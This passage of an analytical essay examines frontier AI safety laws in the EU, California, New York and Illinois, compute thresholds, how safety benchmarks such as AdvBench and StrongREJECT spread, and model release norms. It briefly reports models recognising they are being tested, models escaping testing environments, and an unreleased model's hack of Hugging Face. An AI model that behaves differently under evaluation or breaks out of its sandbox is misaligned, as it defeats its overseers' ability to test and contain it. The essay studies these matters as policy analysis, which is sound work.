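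A signatory to the Code must write a framework and submit it to the EU's AI Office. It must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it has set in advance. The Code therefore keeps the whole conditional sequence, including the duty to stop, but lets the company decide which risks are acceptable.

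California's SB 53 left out the duty to stop. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, was "much narrower than its predecessor" and relied on transparency, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill also lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

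The law's main duties fall on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text, lists ten topics that a company's framework must address. They include its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of model weights and its handling of risks from models it uses internally. The company must explain how it "approaches" each topic, but it doesn't have to adopt any particular threshold, test or safeguard.

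Once the company publishes a framework, it must follow it or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It must review the framework every year and justify any significant change within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The voluntary policies could not impose such duties on rival companies.

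The legislature said it chose this form because it found that major developers had already established frameworks as an "industry best practice", but not all of them reported consistently. Lawmakers treated the norm's existence as evidence in its favor and made it harder to abandon, because a company that preferred another approach to safety would have to maintain a framework as well.

New York openly copied much of California's law. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition of changes, objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's,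 according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final law omits the ban. It also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, MultiState notes.

The shared wording shows that New York copied from California's law. California's law opens by praising the state's "remarkable public and private universities" and the benefits of AI for wildfire forecasting. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) praises New York's universities in the same words and cites the same benefit for wildfire forecasting. Both cover the same ten topics in the same order. New York tightened a few requirements. Companies must describe their practices "in detail", they have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a repeated violation can cost $3 million. A new office in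 the state's financial regulator can write further rules.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers the same ten topics and adds a yearly audit by an independent auditor with no financial stake in the developer. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. Illinois lawmakers restored a requirement that New York's had removed, which shows that they were not bound to copy everything. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Act as the first to require such audits.

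| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who sets the thresholds | The company, within the Code's criteria | The company | The company | The company |
| Must hold back a model that is too risky | Yes, by its own criteria | Only if its framework promises to | Only if its framework promises to | Only if its framework promises to |
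| Outside checks | Independent testers, with exceptions | Company describes its approach | Company describes its approach | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Of METR's five parts, the state laws adopted the headings for limits, protections and evaluation but left the content to the companies. They omitted the pause from the response part and do not cover drawing out a model's full abilities in testing. METR had expected outsiders to demand more than companies demanded of themselves, but on these points the states demanded less than most companies had already promised in their frameworks.

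The duty to follow one's own framework may also discourage strong promises, because a company that pledges to withhold a model until an outside auditor approves it is much easier to catch breaking its word than one that promises to consult outsiders "as appropriate". In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, and Stelling and colleagues judged its voluntary policy more comprehensive. If other companies do the same, the laws may enforce a minimum while more ambitious promises remain voluntary.

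Supporters have a reasonable defense of the state laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, argues that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves society exposed. A law that gathers evidence is supposed to ease this dilemma. But the guide also says California's first implementation choices will likely shape how the state manages risks for years, and other states are already building on those choices.

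The laws, like the companies' policies, came from a small network of people. Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the Carnegie guide, was a vice-chair of a group that drafted the EU Code. Other contributors to the guide have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that receives the incident reports. The overlap has an innocent explanation, since expertise in this field is scarce, but it makes agreement between two legal texts weaker evidence that separate experts reached the same conclusion.

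Matching other states' laws is now an advantage in itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in all of them. A fourth state that used the same template would add little to a company's costs, while one with a different scheme would meet much more resistance. Newsom encouraged states to follow the template when he called SB 53 a blueprint for them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

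California may be the first to depart from the template. In November 2026 the governor released recommendations that the state, instead of the companies, should set baseline standards. Developers would undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, and the state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors. The legislature has not acted on these proposals, but they would restore much of what SB 53 left out. The governor's office justified them by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments.

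### Two numbers for computing power

Laws on frontier AI also have to define which models they cover, and most do so by the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The three American states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

For a typical language model, a common estimate of the total is

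*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold and below the American one.

The higher number entered American policy in October 2023, when President Joe Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report on models above 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047 used the same figure in 2024 and added a training cost of more than $100 million. New York's original RAISE Act had both conditions, according to MultiState. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost condition, and New York and Illinois then adopted California's definition. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the phrase "integer or floating-point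 operations" appears in all three state laws.

European negotiators settled on the lower threshold in December 2023. By most estimates GPT-4, then the leading model, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the European threshold covered the best existing models, while the American one was just above them. Both numbers marked the industry's frontier at the end of 2023, and neither came from a study showing that models become dangerous at that point. The legislative findings in California and New York cite no evidence for those states' thresholds.

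Computing power is a reasonable first filter because developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can sometimes check it, and using it spares small companies from rules meant for large ones. These reasons support having some threshold, but they would support 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 equally well.

The right threshold also changes as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, below even the European threshold. The state definitions count a model's original training and later modifications. They do not mention the computation behind a stronger model whose outputs helped train it, so a developer could produce a capable model with a fairly small official total.

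SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition. The department must consider technological developments and scientific literature, as well as the thresholds in federal law and international standards. Those thresholds could mislead it, because if other governments took their numbers from the same executive order, their agreement is not evidence that 10^26 is right.

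Habit seems to be almost the only thing keeping the threshold at 10^26. Developers already deal with different thresholds in Europe and America, so a third would be a nuisance but not a major obstacle. Its spread between legislatures looks more like an information cascade, in which each assumes that an earlier one had a reason, than lock-in through payoffs. If so, one good study of which models are dangerous could be enough to change the threshold.

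## Are safety evaluations adopted for their quality?

Safety frameworks, and the state laws that require them, leave the choice of tests mostly to the developer. There are far more tests than frameworks, so researchers can look for statistical patterns in which tests become widely used. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the most direct attempt, found that safety benchmarks collect more citations if they have a prominent author, but not if their code is better written.

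### Fame, working code and tidy code

The study covers 31 benchmarks published between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and November 2024. Twelve deal with jailbreaks (requests worded so that a model answers something its developer trained it to refuse), thirteen with hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), and six with prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document or web page that hijack a model). For comparison, Chu and colleagues collected 382 papers on the same topics that did not introduce a benchmark.

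Nobody keeps a record of who runs which benchmark, so the researchers used citations as a stand-in for adoption. Their main measure was citation density, the average number of citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. To judge the code, they used two programs that check for errors, complexity and ease of maintenance, and they recorded how often the benchmark's authors updated it. Two doctoral researchers then independently tried to run each benchmark within four hours, and the study used the better result.

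Twelve of the 31 benchmarks (39 percent) ran without modification, nine ran after repairs, three never ran, and seven had no public code. Half of the 24 benchmarks with public code therefore worked as published.

Chu and colleagues measured prominence by the highest h-index among a benchmark's authors. A researcher has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers have at least 40 citations each. The correlation between this highest h-index and citation density was 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Benchmarks with working code also had a higher citation density than those with no accessible code. The study could not show that they had a higher citation density than benchmarks with broken code, which is unsurprising because only three benchmarks were beyond repair.

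No measure of coding standards correlated significantly with citations. But the sample was only 27 code repositories, too few for a correlation weaker than about 0.38 to count as significant, so researchers may still reward tidy code a little.

Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation between prominence and adoption doesn't prove that a famous name causes adoption. Adoption can't have done much to cause the prominence, because one successful paper raises an h-index by at most one. But eminent researchers may write better benchmarks, or be better at choosing subjects that other people want to study. Random assignment would separate these explanations from the effect of the name, as it did in the experiments with planted donations and votes, but researchers would find it hard to assign famous names to benchmarks at random.

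Merton's condition for a Matthew effect was that the contributions be of nearly equal quality. Code quality is a poor guide to whether benchmarks meet that condition, because a benchmark with excellent code can still contain useless questions. The finding on coding standards therefore doesn't show whether researchers choose benchmarks that measure safety well.

Citations are also a loose measure of use. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, read 365 papers that cited one of twenty benchmark datasets and found that only a small fraction reported a result on it. A famous author's benchmark might therefore attract many citations but few users.

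### Concentration before safety benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers were converging on a few datasets well before most safety benchmarks existed. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traced the datasets that papers used between 2015 and 2020. For each research task, the researchers calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality that the Music Lab researchers applied to songs. The median was 0.60 by 2020, and their model estimates that the coefficient rose by 0.11 in five years. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses in the sample.

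Researchers often preferred a well-known dataset to one designed for their purpose. Only about 7 percent of papers on generating images used a dataset built for that task. Koch and colleagues suspect a Matthew effect, because a good score on a recognised dataset gives a researcher credibility even when a more specific dataset would be technically more appropriate.

They also give two good reasons for concentration: a field can't tell whether a benchmark is any good until many people have worked with it, and some data, such as medical records, are available to only a few institutions. The trend was weaker in research on language, the field from which most safety benchmarks come.

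Ott and colleagues compared twenty widely used datasets with twenty that hardly anyone used, all with first results in 2018. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the others. But the popular datasets also covered more tasks, and 35 percent had a public leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. Both reputation and usefulness seem to have helped, and forty datasets are too few to show which helped more.

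A popular dataset can stay in use even after it is withdrawn. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a dataset that went offline in June 2019 after press coverage. Copies remained free to download, and researchers kept using them in publications.

### Seven popular benchmarks out of 195

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018 and places only seven in its "Popular" tier. A benchmark qualifies for that tier by being a clear community standard or by having many citations, so the tier measures adoption rather than quality. The code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks are stale.

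Solanke argues that people often choose a benchmark by its reputation and headline numbers without reading how it works. The catalogue contains no survey of users to support this, but it shows how such users could go wrong. One benchmark's "safety score" measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, while another's is a weighted measure of medical safety, so two papers that both report a safety score may not be comparable.

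*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and asks whether they measure what they claim to. Of these, 170 test only for dangers the designers had specified in advance, and 166 rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those justify the distinction.

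A pass rate can be a poor guide to risk because some requests are much more common than others. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that are of this kind.

In the review's example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content, so its failure rates, 2.2 and 15.2 percent, differ by a factor of seven. But in a collection of real conversations with chatbots, about 0.05 percent of queries concerned self-harm and 5.9 percent were sexual. Multiplying each failure rate by the share of queries suggests that the model would fail on self-harm about once in 90,000 queries and on sexual content about once in 110, a difference of more than 800 times. The review's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from this calculation. Even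 adjusted for frequency, the failure rates leave out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could do more damage than many sexual ones.

These faults are so common that a researcher who cared only about quality often could not have chosen a much better benchmark. Finding out whether a worse benchmark can stay in use requires a case where a better one was available.

### Why researchers still use AdvBench

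AdvBench is a list of 520 harmful requests that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, along with a method for attacking language models. According to Solanke, AdvBench has more than 2,600 citations, although it has never appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench ask for bomb-making instructions. Another seems to misunderstand eco-terrorism as terrorism against the environment. A language model wrote the requests. The paper says that lists written this way also tend to include requests that nobody could answer or that models don't refuse, though its examples of those come from other datasets.

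Their replacement, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests in six categories. They checked that the leading models refused every one, and that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. HarmBench, which appeared at about the same time, has 400 text requests and 110 that involve images, according to *Self-ReSET* (2026), a paper on training models to recover from unsafe reasoning.

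The larger improvement was in scoring. Many earlier papers counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model did not refuse, even if the reply was gibberish. StrongREJECT uses another language model to judge each reply and calculates

score = (1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*) / 2,

where *refused* is 0 or 1 and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 jailbroken requests, answers 30 with nonsense and gives 10 fairly useful replies, each scoring 1 for specific and 0.5 for convincing. Counting non-refusals gives a success rate of 40 percent, while the StrongREJECT average is 7.5 percent.

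To see which method was more accurate, Souly and colleagues asked five people to rate how much each of 1,361 replies would help an attacker. The table compares several automatic scorers with the median human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Scoring method | Average overstatement | Average error | Correlation with human ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for refusal phrases | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
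| HarmBench's classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Ranking jailbreaks by searching responses for refusal phrases tended to put them in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues found that this was partly because the jailbreaks that are best at stopping a model from refusing also tend to make its answers worse. They were testing their own evaluator on their own requests, but HarmBench's classifier, which came from a different team, did almost as well. Two tests better than AdvBench were therefore available from 2024.

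Researchers adopted StrongREJECT and HarmBench but kept using AdvBench. *Self-ReSET* uses StrongREJECT and HarmBench, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026), on teaching models when to refuse, uses both plus a third test. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses HarmBench and AdvBench, and praises AdvBench's "standardized and diverse distribution". "Diverse" overstates AdvBench's range, since 24 of its requests are about bombs. Standardization is a better reason to use it, because readers can more easily interpret results on a familiar benchmark.

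Some uses of AdvBench are harmless. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) uses it to compare versions of the same model after different training, so a badly worded request affects every version. AdvBench even had an advantage over BeaverTails, another popular dataset, because a model that has trained on the test questions may do well without being any safer. Only 2 of AdvBench's 520 requests also appeared in the source of the safety training data, compared with 196 of 1,000 in BeaverTails.

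The desire for comparable results does not fully explain AdvBench's survival, because the results are often not comparable. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports both AdvBench and StrongREJECT, but replaces StrongREJECT's scorer with its own so that it can compare results across its tests. *Safety for Whom?* also uses different scorers. It lists 602 HarmBench requests, while *Self-ReSET* uses 400. Results reported under the same test name can therefore come from different questions, scorers or both, which removes much of the benefit of a common test.

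This is a weak form of lock-in at most. Souly and colleagues say they can run a dozen jailbreaks on all of StrongREJECT, with scoring, in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Adding the better test takes little time or money, but dropping the older one means losing comparisons with earlier papers or rerunning other people's methods to recover them. So researchers tend to accumulate tests. They kept using AdvBench while also adopting rival tests, as one would expect when adopters can choose more than one option.

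Some later tests also reuse requests from AdvBench. About a tenth of StrongREJECT's requests come from it, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* includes a test made of 50 AdvBench requests that other researchers had rewritten to be more persuasive. So an early test can influence later ones even after researchers stop running it.

### What developers and governments run

AI developers are under less pressure than academics to use the same evaluations as earlier papers. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 different benchmarks, mostly for general ability. That variety suggests the industry has not locked in to a small fixed set, although a few benchmarks were much more common than the rest.

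Anthropic's reports from 2026 combine the company's own tests with outside organizations' tests. The card for Claude Mythos Preview covers cybersecurity, alignment and the model's welfare, along with Anthropic's tests for its Responsible Scaling Policy and legal compliance framework. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 credits the nonprofit Center for AI Safety with contributing to a virology test. It also reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and lists that benchmark beside Anthropic's own alignment tests.

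An outside benchmark has obvious merit because a company that writes its own test can make it too easy. But only a small group of people supplies these benchmarks. Andy Zou, AdvBench's lead author, also co-wrote HarmBench and co-founded Gray Swan. Zou's work may be in demand because it is good, or because an early success made the next one easier. Either explanation could produce the correlation that Chu and colleagues found. If this is cumulative advantage, it belongs to the people who write the tests, so it can continue after any one test falls out of use.

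A company also has reasons to repeat its own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports its risk assessment partly by comparing the model with Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Such comparisons are easier when both models have been given the same tests. A developer that switches to a new test therefore probably loses more by giving up comparisons with its own earlier results than by giving up comparisons with competitors.

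Government testers write many of their own evaluations too. Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks or help with biological or chemical weapons, and it tries to break developers' safeguards. It doesn't publish all of its test questions, because some would help an attacker and because a developer could train on them. This secrecy protects a test's validity, but it also prevents the test from becoming a standard that others can run.

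### How shared software affects the choice

The institute's software may be its greatest influence on which tests others choose. In 2024 it released Inspect, a free program for building and running evaluations, and researchers have since contributed ready-made versions of many public benchmarks, including StrongREJECT. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool that uses one AI model to probe another for bad behaviour, runs on Inspect.

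A benchmark maintained in shared software of this kind needs repairing only once, which addresses a problem that Chu and colleagues documented. Of the 27 benchmarks with code repositories, 21 relied on OpenAI's software library, and six of those had problems because OpenAI had changed how the library worked. The study's two testers fixed the broken code in different ways. Both versions ran, but two laboratories that made such repairs separately could get different scores for the same model without knowing why.

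The program also weakens lock-in among the tests it includes by making it easier to switch between them. Even the benchmarks that Chu and colleagues managed to run took about two hours on average to set up and execute. If a researcher can run any of a hundred tests with similar commands, years of experience with one are no longer much of a reason to stay with it.

A new benchmark that nobody has adapted for Inspect is at a disadvantage, because it has to be noticeably better to justify the extra work. The volunteers and staff who decide which tests to include could therefore give some of them an early lead, as a ranked list did for songs in Music Lab. They could use that power well by checking a test's validity before adding it, but they could just as easily choose tests for convenience and reputation.

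The Inspect software is a stronger candidate for lock-in than any single benchmark. Each new test written for Inspect makes it more useful to the next laboratory, which is the indirect network effect that Klemperer described for computer hardware and the programs that run on it. A laboratory that leaves also has to rewrite its tests. But Inspect is open-source, so its users can modify it if it falls behind, and lock-in is much less risky for them than for the customers of a company that owns its standard.

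### How quickly tests wear out

Benchmarks, unlike keyboards and railway gauges, become less useful when they succeed. Once all the best models get nearly the same high score, a test can no longer distinguish between them. Akhtar and colleagues call this saturation and found it in nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they analysed. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

They measure it by comparing the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅:

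*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *E*,

and *E* is the statistical uncertainty in the difference. *S* is close to 1 when the top five are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are clearly apart. For a test with 400 questions and scores of 95 and 91 percent, *S* is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth model scored 75 percent, *S* would be only 0.03.

The proportion of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how *E* is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, which treats a test with 400 questions as if it had 20, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. Using all 400 would reduce *S* in the first example from 0.78 to less than 0.01, or from high saturation to very low. When the researchers made this change, only 18 percent of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from most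 to least saturated was much the same. The link between age and saturation is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

Saturation can be good news on a test of refusals. If every model refuses all 520 of AdvBench's requests, developers may have solved the problem of plainly worded harmful requests. But a high score on a test of dangerous abilities leaves the developer unable to rule out a danger. When Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run online influence campaigns, the score fell in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. A developer in that position needs a harder test, even if it has many earlier results on the old one.

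A second reason to replace evaluations is that models sometimes suspect they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers that it thought it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test gives little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. New questions may not fix this, because a model can recognise an artificial situation it has never seen before. Testers may have to build more realistic scenarios or study models in ordinary use.

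A popular public test is especially exposed to both problems because its questions are all over the internet and can end up in training data. In Arthur's model, a benchmark's payoff may rise with its first adopters, who gain comparable scores, then fall with later ones as the questions leak and models learn to pass. Hydroelectric power also had falling returns, which prevent one option from taking over permanently.

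Akhtar and colleagues did not find that public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones, which counts against this argument. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect much of a difference. None of their results is specific to safety tests.

New safety benchmarks appear so often that no single set of questions is likely to become locked in as the QWERTY keyboard did. HarmBench and StrongREJECT appeared within a year of AdvBench, and researchers were soon using them. The format has changed less. All three tests present a model with a list of forbidden requests and measure how often it complies, and most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed also test for known dangers and report a pass rate. Writing a new list of requests is much easier than designing a test for a danger nobody has thought of, so the format could last through many generations of tests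 whether or not it is the best one.

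## Why has no single norm for releasing models prevailed?

At the end of 2026, some leading developers publish their models' weights, others sell access, and some keep their strongest models from the public. Several do more than one of these. No single norm has prevailed, even though lock-in should be more likely for release norms than for tests, because a developer cannot both publish a model's weights and keep them secret.

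### Staged release

AI researchers used to share the models they trained routinely. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) called it unusual when OpenAI broke with this custom in February 2019. OpenAI had built GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only a version about 8 percent of the full size. OpenAI (2019) feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It expected some other groups to reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many published it at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be mistaken. Many academics were hostile, and some thought OpenAI wanted publicity.

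In May OpenAI began to call its approach "staged release", which meant publishing successively larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. MIT Technology Review describes this as a revision of the original decision to withhold the model. OpenAI published a version about a quarter of the full size that month, a half-size version in August and the whole model in November. It also lent the larger versions to selected research groups before publishing them.

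Other developers copied the idea for a while. According to OpenAI, the software company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington explicitly adopted similar approaches. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own model, noting that it was the same size as models that were already public.

AI21's comparison helps explain why the norm was fragile. Withholding a model does little good once somebody else publishes an equally capable one, so the norm works only while everyone able to break it holds back. OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. If six groups each have a 90 percent chance of holding back and decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 53 percent, and with twenty groups it falls to 12 percent.

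Other developers released larger models between August and November, which removed much of the reason for OpenAI to stage its own release. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. It then released its next major model in a different way.

### Access through a paid interface

In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API). Outside software sends text to a model on the company's computers and gets text back, so the weights never leave the company. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice: sales would help pay for research, the models were too large for most people to run, and the company could change or end access if someone misused them. It admitted a limited group of customers, reviewed each application before it went live, and planned to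 broaden access over time.

That plan followed the GPT-2 precedent of widening access in steps, but OpenAI now added users instead of publishing bigger versions. The new method also brought in money, which staged release had not. By September 2020 the API had attracted tens of thousands of applications, and OpenAI had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020).

In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) gave an example of what controlling access to models can achieve. With Microsoft, it had detected state-backed hackers using its models and disrupted their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI had a commercial interest in making this argument. The argument is sound but limited, because how much the hackers lost depends on how good a model they could download elsewhere.

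### Open weights in America and China

Meta's Llama models made open weights the main alternative. Meta sent the first version to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked it within about a week. That July Meta published Llama 2 for most commercial uses. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote of "open-source AI becoming the industry standard", as Fortune (2025) recalls. (Many people say Llama was never open source in the strict sense, because its licence restricted what users could do.)

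OpenAI's submission lists the usual reasons for publishing weights, including a better-known brand, easier recruitment and outside developers who improve the company's technology. Meta also earned its money from advertising, so it gave up less revenue by publishing a model than OpenAI would have.

Chinese companies soon did more than Meta to advance the open-weight norm. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a model that rivalled OpenAI's best, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI published two open-weight models that August but kept selling access to its strongest ones. By October 2026, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models were better than any Western one except two that American companies had just announced, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert,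 2026). The leading Chinese models were Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. Open weights probably suit Chinese companies partly because foreign customers who would hesitate to send data to China can run the models themselves.

Meanwhile, Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened, and the company turned to proprietary models that it could charge for, as The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* describes. Meta resumed publishing weights in August 2026 with a small model called Muse Glimmer. Zuckerberg warned against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies or governments, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that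 he also wanted the United States to lower its barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones.

In October Meta followed both norms within four days. On the 12th it began selling access to its most capable models, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced. On the 15th it published the weights of a weaker model, announced in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. The licence for Muse Spark Open also protects revenue. Lambert notes that a company with sales above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta to use the model in its products.

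### Selected users and internal use

OpenAI's 2024 submission suggested another option for a model that posed severe risks, which was to limit access at first and warn the operators of vital infrastructure, much as security researchers avoid publicising a software flaw until somebody has fixed it. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026. Its Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

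*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, describes a debate at both companies over whether to stop releasing their most advanced models. Both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the unreleased ones can be released safely. Some would keep them for internal use, perhaps while selling products built with them for science or business. Others would stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

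Anthropic's reply was that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Recent events support this, because unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. Internal use prevents outsiders from misusing a model, but it doesn't stop the model from breaking out of a test. It also keeps the benefits with the developer. For example, an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis using an unreleased version of Claude that mathematicians elsewhere did not have.

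The table gives the developers' positions in late 2026.

| Developer | Strongest models offered to outsiders | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid access, sometimes for selected users first | None |
| OpenAI | Paid access | Less capable models |
| Google | Paid access | Less capable models |
| Meta | Paid access | Less capable models |
| Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI | Open weights | Their strongest released models |

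### What a company can take back

A company that sells access to a model can withdraw that access the same day, but it cannot recall weights once it has published them, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. This difference can justify caution even when open weights would probably do more good.

Suppose open weights would bring society 10 units of benefit a year for five years, and paid access would bring 8. There is a 20 percent chance that the model will also cause 30 units of harm a year, and whether it does will be clear after the first year. Publishing the weights is worth 50 − 0.2 × 150 = 20 units on average. Paid access is worth 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (8 − 30) = 27.6, because the company can stop after a year if harm appears. The best plan is to sell access for a year and then publish if no harm has appeared, which is worth 0.8 × 48 + 0.2 × (8 − 30) = 34.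 Publishing at once is better only if the chance of harm is below 2.5 percent.

Meta seems to have done something like this. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and Meta published it after releasing Muse Spark 1.3. If so, staged release has returned as a delay between selling a model and publishing it. But a year of paid access does not test everything, because customers cannot retrain the model as freely as people who hold the weights. OpenAI's submission therefore recommends that developers test harmful modifications themselves before publishing.

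A release can be permanent without locking in the norm behind it. Llama's weights will stay in circulation for good, but they did not oblige Meta to publish Muse Wonder, and Meta changed its policy within about three years. A company can easily withdraw paid access to any one model, but it may find paid access harder to give up as a policy if it depends on revenue that it cannot easily replace.

Past releases still influence later ones. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can download it and nobody can fully withdraw it, so other developers gain less by withholding a similar one. AI21 relied on this reasoning in 2019. The order of releases therefore has a lasting effect on which abilities are public, but each company remains free to decide whether to release a model more capable than those already published.

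### Why documentation spread more widely

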